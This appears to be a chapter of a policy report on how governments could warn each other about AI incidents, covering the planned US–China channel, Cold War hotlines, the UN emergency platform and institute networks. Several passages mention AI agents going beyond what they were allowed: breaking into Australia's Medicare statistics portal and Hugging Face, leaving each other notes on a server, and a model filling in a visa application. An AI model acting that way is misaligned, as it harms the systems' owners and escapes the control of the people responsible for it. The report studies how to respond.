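| CAC and planning agency, China | Before a model's release, with no incident | Whatever officials learn from visits to companies; cybersecurity incidents within hours | Broad powers over companies, divided among agencies |
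| AI Security Institute, UK | When a test shows a dangerous ability | Models that developers agree to share, with no general deadline | Nothing; it advises ministers |
| Scientific panel and AI Office, EU | When the panel suspects a concrete risk, or the Commission does | Qualified alerts, with no deadline; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict or recall it |
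| CAISSI and the NSA's security centre, US | After a control near miss | Voluntary reports | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force, US | On any sign it hears about | Informal notices until the reporting system exists | Nothing itself; the FTC and Justice Department can enforce existing law |
| New York's oversight office, from January 2027 | After a reportable incident | Reports within 72 hours | Penalties through the courts, but no emergency shutdown |
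| Office of Emergency Services, California | Usually after serious harm | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing; the expert panel has proposed a state shutdown power |
| National market surveillance authorities, EU | After a serious incident, for reports under Article 73 | Reports within 2 to 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | Correction, withdrawal or recall of a system |

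## Can governments warn each other about an AI incident in time?

Governments cannot yet count on warning each other in time. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but by early December neither had announced that it was working. The UN's new AI bodies meet on a fixed schedule and receive no incident reports. Even with a working channel, governments could share only what they knew, and they usually found out late about the incidents of 2026.

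### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither step gave either country a way to warn the other about an AI accident.

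The US proposed a channel for AI incident warnings with China on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The next day he spoke of an "incident line". He said the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who work for no government, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. A government could use the channel to report a rogue AI system it had detected anywhere in the world, or to explain that its own system's actions were not an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

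Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), was nearly the same but used "AI" instead of "SI". Both governments promised another round of talks by November, but neither gave a date for opening the channel. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

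Bessent discussed the channel again in a speech on 10 November. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. "Serious" is broader than "national security", though the change may reflect loose wording. Six days later VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operating and that the two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

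Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control (Rediff, 2026), and the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI. Nobody announced that the channel had opened. Biden and Xi had reached a similar result two years earlier. A principle about human control is easier to agree on than a channel, because it needs no staff, equipment or definition of an incident.

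The two presidents have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Sky News Arabia (2026) expects them to meet.

By 5 December, 71 days had passed since the White House announcement. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened 71 days after American and Soviet negotiators signed the agreement on it in 1963, but that agreement already specified the cable routes and equipment. The public agreement of 2026 was a single sentence. The channel is therefore not especially late, but the governments have not shown that they have done the work needed before opening it.

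### What the two governments have not settled

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. Two specialists suggested different thresholds to VOA. Paul Triolo said a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

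If the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal had instead hit a Chinese portal, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning as soon as US officials learned of it. Chan's threshold would not have, because the model reached no patient records and no service stopped working. Governments would find Chan's threshold easier to accept, since they would rarely have to admit anything. But the channel would then open only after harm such as a hospital closure, and it would carry so few messages that its staff would get little practice.

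It's also unclear who would answer an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not name anyone to staff the channel. Bessent and He are economic officials who also negotiate over tariffs, so an alert sent through them might arrive during a trade dispute. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that word should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons. These suggestions are compatible, since technical staff could answer at any hour and follow a short list of cases in which they must wake a minister.

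The desk also needs information from companies. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, consider this more urgent than the line itself, because developers in China and the US don't currently supply the information it would have to carry. They suggest that China's internet regulator could decide how companies should report while technical institutes develop the tests. For the US, they want Congress or the White House to make testing rules for advanced models mandatory. OpenAI took 54 days to notice its model's intrusion in Australia. If the victim had been Chinese, even a good line would not have let American officials send a warning before then.

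The channel would depend less on companies coming forward when the victim notices an incident first. The victim's government could then ask another government whether the traffic comes from one of that country's developers, a question Hugging Face needed answered in July. But any answer would be only as reliable as the developers' logs, and a developer might say in good faith that the traffic wasn't theirs and be wrong.

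The last open question is what the sender and recipient of an alert would have to do. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks that if American AI agents accidentally got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how the US government would assure China that this was not an attack. At a minimum, the sender could promise to have the agents stopped and their logs preserved, and the recipient could promise to acknowledge the message within an hour and name a technical contact. American and Soviet negotiators wrote comparable duties for nuclear accidents more than 50 years ago.

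### What the Moscow–Washington line achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages can be translated carefully and give the reader time to think. Operators at each end tested it every hour, often by sending passages from literature.

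The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first major use in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when the American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, which Israel said was a mistake. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship from a carrier, and Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate.

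An AI channel would need to carry a similar message, explaining alarming activity before the other side misreads it. But Johnson knew what his own aircraft were doing, and Soviet ships were close enough to see whether the aircraft behaved as he had described. In an AI incident, US officials might not know what a company's agents were doing, and Chinese officials might have no independent way to check the US account.

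The first message of that war also took an awkward route. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled that the duty officer telephoned him about it because the line ended at the Pentagon, not at the White House. Nearly four years of hourly tests had kept the equipment working, but senior officials still did not know where the messages would arrive. Tests of an AI channel should therefore include occasional practice alerts that someone with authority has to answer.

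### The 1971 agreement and the risk reduction centres

The 1963 link did not oblige either government to send anything. An agreement of September 1971 requires each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon it is must also try to make it harmless. Each government must also warn the other if missile-detection systems pick up unidentified objects, or if someone appears to be interfering with those systems, when this could create a risk of war.

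This trigger is preventive because the duty begins before any explosion. It also covers unexplained events, so a government shouldn't wait until it has found the cause. An AI version might require a warning when an AI agent from one country may have entered a critical system in the other, even if its developer is still investigating. The weakness is the condition about a risk of war, because the sender has to judge how frightened its rival might be. A list of systems where a suspected breach always requires a warning, such as power grids, hospitals and military networks, would leave less to judgement.

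In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, with staff on duty around the clock. The centres mostly exchange formatted notices about missile launches and about weapons that treaties limit. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices, or nearly six a day, in the 12 years before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

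Some of this traffic continued even as relations collapsed. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new kind of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Its spokesman said Russia had no obligation to warn the US about a missile of that range, but that the Moscow centre had automatically sent a notice 30 minutes before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed it had received one. The warning gave American officers who saw the launch less reason to fear that it was the start of a nuclear attack.

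The centres also provide a precedent for adding a new kind of incident to an existing channel. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use them for warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to tell Russia to stop interfering in the US presidential election, and got a noncommittal reply. The message quickly reached the right place, but it could not make Russia admit to deliberate interference.

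### The calls that Beijing did not take

American officials have had more trouble reaching Chinese officials in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island. US diplomats and officers telephoned their Chinese contacts, who did not answer or return the calls for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

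By 2008 the American and Chinese defence ministries had a dedicated telephone link. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said a few days later that the US had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

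The two failures had different causes. The silence in 2001 was probably because lower-ranking officials did not want to speak before China's leaders had agreed on a position. This problem would be worse in an AI incident, because the facts would be harder to establish and several agencies would have to agree. Officials could reduce it by authorizing a duty desk in advance to confirm receipt and exchange technical facts without commenting on blame. The refusal in 2023 was a political choice that no procedure for duty officers would have changed. Some Chinese analysts have long argued that crisis hotlines are like seat belts for a reckless driver, since they make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

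Calls between the US and Chinese militaries have sometimes worked. In October 2020 Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested China feared an imminent American attack, and assured him that none was coming. Both officers stood to gain from that conversation, but in 2023 Chinese leaders may have thought answering a US call would make them look weak.

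A call about an AI accident might be more like the 2020 call, at least if it comes from the government whose company caused the accident, because the government receiving it would be the injured party and have nothing to confess. A call from the victim's government would be harder to answer because it could sound like an accusation.

### Why routine messages may matter more than the line

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the US and China need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The history mostly supports this. If officials use a line only in emergencies, every message is a political event. The sender has to decide whether the matter is serious enough to send one, and the recipient has to ask ministers before replying. When a line carries six messages a day, neither has much to decide. Staff also learn whom to call and discover problems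 such as an expired password or a bad translation before an emergency.

Routine messages also help people interpret an unusual one. An official who has received 50 accurate notices about minor AI incidents has some grounds for trusting the next one, unlike an official whose first message arrives during a blackout.

There is a little evidence that China would take part in such exchanges. In September 2024 it gave the US advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts at the September 2026 summit as an attempt to make stability more durable, according to ABC News. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic goal for now was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

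Small mistakes are the obvious material for routine notices. For example, a US company's agent might fill in a form on a Chinese government website, as Anthropic's model did with the US visa application. Such a notice would slightly embarrass the company but harm nobody. The two desks could exchange notices every week, even if only to confirm that they had nothing to report.

The two governments could also warn each other about planned releases of open-weight models, which neither could recall. Lee and Hedlin point to a framework associated with the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia that sorts models by risk. Developers can publish "green" models in full, must release "yellow" ones in stages or through controlled access, and must hold back "red" ones until a review. If each government told the other whenever a model received a yellow or red rating, the warning would come before any incident.

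The nuclear example has limits as evidence. Treaties required most of the notices that the risk reduction centres sent and specified their contents, but the US and China have no such treaty on AI. Routine exchanges can also stop, as the New START notices did in 2023. Nobody can show that the centres prevented a war, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that a channel with daily work stays staffed, and that its staff can pass on an urgent message even when their governments are barely speaking.

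A direct but less encouraging precedent is the hotline that Barack Obama and Xi agreed to set up in 2015 for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with cybercrime. It was part of a dialogue that lapsed within a few years. The AI channel also belongs to a dialogue created by two presidents at a summit, so it may need its own staff and budget to outlast those presidents.

### What a warning gives away

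When a government warns a rival about its own AI accident, the rival may not believe it. Suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents in a power company's network and think it 30% likely that the US government sent them. The US then tells them the intrusion was an accident. An innocent government would send this message 90% of the time, but a guilty one might send it 50% of the time as cover. The message therefore lowers the officials' estimate only to 19% (0.15 / 0.78).

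Suppose the message also contains details that they can check, such as the agents' network addresses and the exact minute at which the developer will shut them down. An innocent government would again send such a message 90% of the time, but a guilty one would do so only 5% of the time, because it would lose its access. If the details prove correct, the estimated probability of guilt falls to about 2% (0.015 / 0.645).

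The details that make a warning believable can also help a rival. The agents' addresses may reveal how a developer runs its tests. Their route into the network may depend on a software flaw that other organisations have not fixed. Even the fact of the break-in suggests what an unreleased model can do. Trump has said he does not want to open up American AI to China, because the US is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters the day after the channel was announced, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

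Software flaws are the hardest thing for governments to warn each other about. Chinese rules require technology suppliers to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within two days, and US officials fear that China's state hackers exploit them. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own operations, so Chinese officials have the same reason to be wary of sharing them. An agency could partly avoid this problem by telling the software's maker first and sending the other government only a temporary way to block the attack.

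A first message needs little secret information. It could give the time, the systems affected, how to recognise and block the traffic, whether the developer has stopped the agents, and whom to call. It could leave out the model's name, its training and the prompts it received. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts through periods of tension will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

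Keeping quiet about an incident may hide less than officials expect, because a victim with good logs will discover what the model could do anyway and will wonder why nobody warned it. Silence is more tempting when the victim has noticed nothing, and spies might prefer to use an accidental way into a rival's ministry. Under the US practices of October 2026, one of the two offices that receive voluntary reports of control incidents belongs to the NSA, whose job includes foreign surveillance. The NSA may well have good technical reasons to see the reports, but it should not be the only office that decides whether to warn China.

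### The UN emergency platform

The US–China channel would leave out almost every other country, including Australia, the victim in one of the most serious incidents of 2026. The UN includes nearly all of them. In March 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an "emergency platform" for complex global shocks, his term for crises that affect many countries and several parts of life at once. His list of possible causes included pandemics, large-scale disruption in cyberspace and events that nobody had foreseen.

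The platform would have been a set of procedures rather than a new agency. Guterres wanted the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, to give him standing authority to start it when a shock was large enough. He would then have brought together the governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies best able to help, for a limited period, and asked each to commit to specific action. Because he would already have had the authority, nobody would have had to spend time during the crisis negotiating whether he could hold the meeting.

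Some governments disliked giving the secretary-general that authority. They worried about their sovereignty, and about a platform that might duplicate the work of existing UN bodies or intrude on the Security Council's. The Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in September 2024, did not grant the authority. Member states instead asked Guterres to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to global shocks within his existing powers and in consultation with them. He and his successors can still invite governments to talk, or bring a threat to peace before the Security Council under Article 99, but both options existed before 2023.

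The loss for early warning was smaller than it may seem, because even the originally proposed platform was largely reactive and would have convened only for a shock of sufficient scale, severity and reach. It would not have met over AI agents leaving each other notes on a server. It would have been useful later, for example if an AI-driven attack had stopped ports and payment systems in 30 countries and governments needed to share out fuel, engineers and emergency loans. Governments have still not agreed who would convene them to do this in an AI incident.

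### Can the scientific panel or the Global Dialogue react quickly?

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and write a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others to discuss such findings. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

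Neither body is set up to warn governments quickly about an incident. The Dialogue has no duty officers and no procedure for calling an urgent session. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the Geneva meeting, but governments that wanted to discuss the intrusion at the next Dialogue would have had to wait until the following year.

The panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and between meetings its members could presumably write to the secretary-general or speak to the press about something alarming. But the panel cannot demand logs or convene governments, and developers have no duty to send it incident reports. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, can send its alerts to an office with legal powers over developers.

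A scientific group can publish faster. The International AI Safety Report, written by a separate group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, issued two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was falling behind the technology. Governments can learn from such updates that a type of risk is growing, but the updates take weeks or months to write, so they are better suited to revising the thresholds for an alert than to issuing one.

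The UN panel could help most by setting common definitions. If its 40 experts from many countries agreed on a severity scale, two governments could use it on their own channel without either having to accept the other's. But the panel has one important political weakness, which is that the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members.

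### A network of institutes or an agency like the IAEA?

Two proposals would create a body that responds to incidents. One is for a rapid-response network of the national institutes that already test AI models. The other is for an international agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea that OpenAI's leaders raised in 2023 and Guterres said he would support.

| | Network of national AI institutes | Agency modelled on the IAEA |
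|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Months, since the institutes exist | Probably years, since it needs a treaty |
| Speed in an incident | Hours, if each has a duty officer | Hours to relay a notice, much longer to investigate |
| Membership | A small group, without China | Potentially almost every country |
| Access to company data | Whatever developers or national laws provide | Whatever a treaty allows and host governments permit |
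| Source of legitimacy | Technical skill | Broad membership and a legal mandate |

Ten founding members, including the US, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Their staff have since tested models together, so they are already somewhat used to talking to each other, which a hotline requires. To respond to incidents, each institute would have to name someone who answers at any hour, agree on a common message format and get permission to share a company's information abroad. Getting permission is the hardest step, because an institute that has promised to keep test results secret can't simply forward them to nine others.

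The IAEA came into existence more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its inspection system took much longer to develop. Drafting a treaty in advance might help governments set up an AI agency faster, but negotiators would still have to agree on what inspectors could see. Kyle Chan thinks any arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times.

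People often want an IAEA for AI because of its inspectors, who check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA also relays notices of nuclear accidents, which is part of emergency response and a separate job from inspection. An AI agency that only relayed incident notices would be much easier to create, and would need little more than a contact list and a desk staffed around the clock.

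Such a desk would still be useful because each country would need only one line to it. Connecting every pair of countries directly takes 45 lines for ten countries and 17,955 for 190. The sender should be able to choose who receives a message. Otherwise, a government that wants to tell one victim about an unfixed flaw would have to tell everyone. The nuclear notification convention partly allows this choice by letting a country contact its neighbours directly.

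Neither AI institutes nor a treaty agency would be guaranteed access to the logs in which early signs of an incident appear. Most institutes depend on the goodwill of developers, who tend to share models for testing but not records of what went wrong inside the company. A treaty could give an agency firmer rights, but governments can refuse to honour them. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors of AI companies would face a further problem, because a company can delete logs much more easily than a state can hide a reactor.

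Legitimacy affects speed as well as fairness, because officials act sooner on a warning from a source they trust. China might dismiss an alert from a network made up largely of American allies. A universal agency would avoid this, but the US government voted against the UN panel, which suggests it might ignore such an agency or not join it. An agency without the US would have no direct access to most of the developers whose agents caused trouble in 2026.

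Computer security may offer a way to include both rivals sooner. National and corporate emergency teams have exchanged warnings since 1990 through an association called FIRST, whose members include teams from the US and China. They can cooperate on a computer worm without agreeing on much else. US export restrictions did lead FIRST to suspend the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, but the arrangement suggests that the AI institutes could add a Chinese counterpart to a list of incident contacts while keeping it out of their joint work on unreleased models.

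Britain may try to bring the US and China into a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes both countries, to agree on an AI safety "pact" at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. His officials plan to start with private talks after Britain takes over the G20 presidency this month, and few people know what form the pact would take. Common standards seem to be the main aim, but a shared list of contacts who answer at any hour would be an easy first step, and governments could agree on it before the summit.
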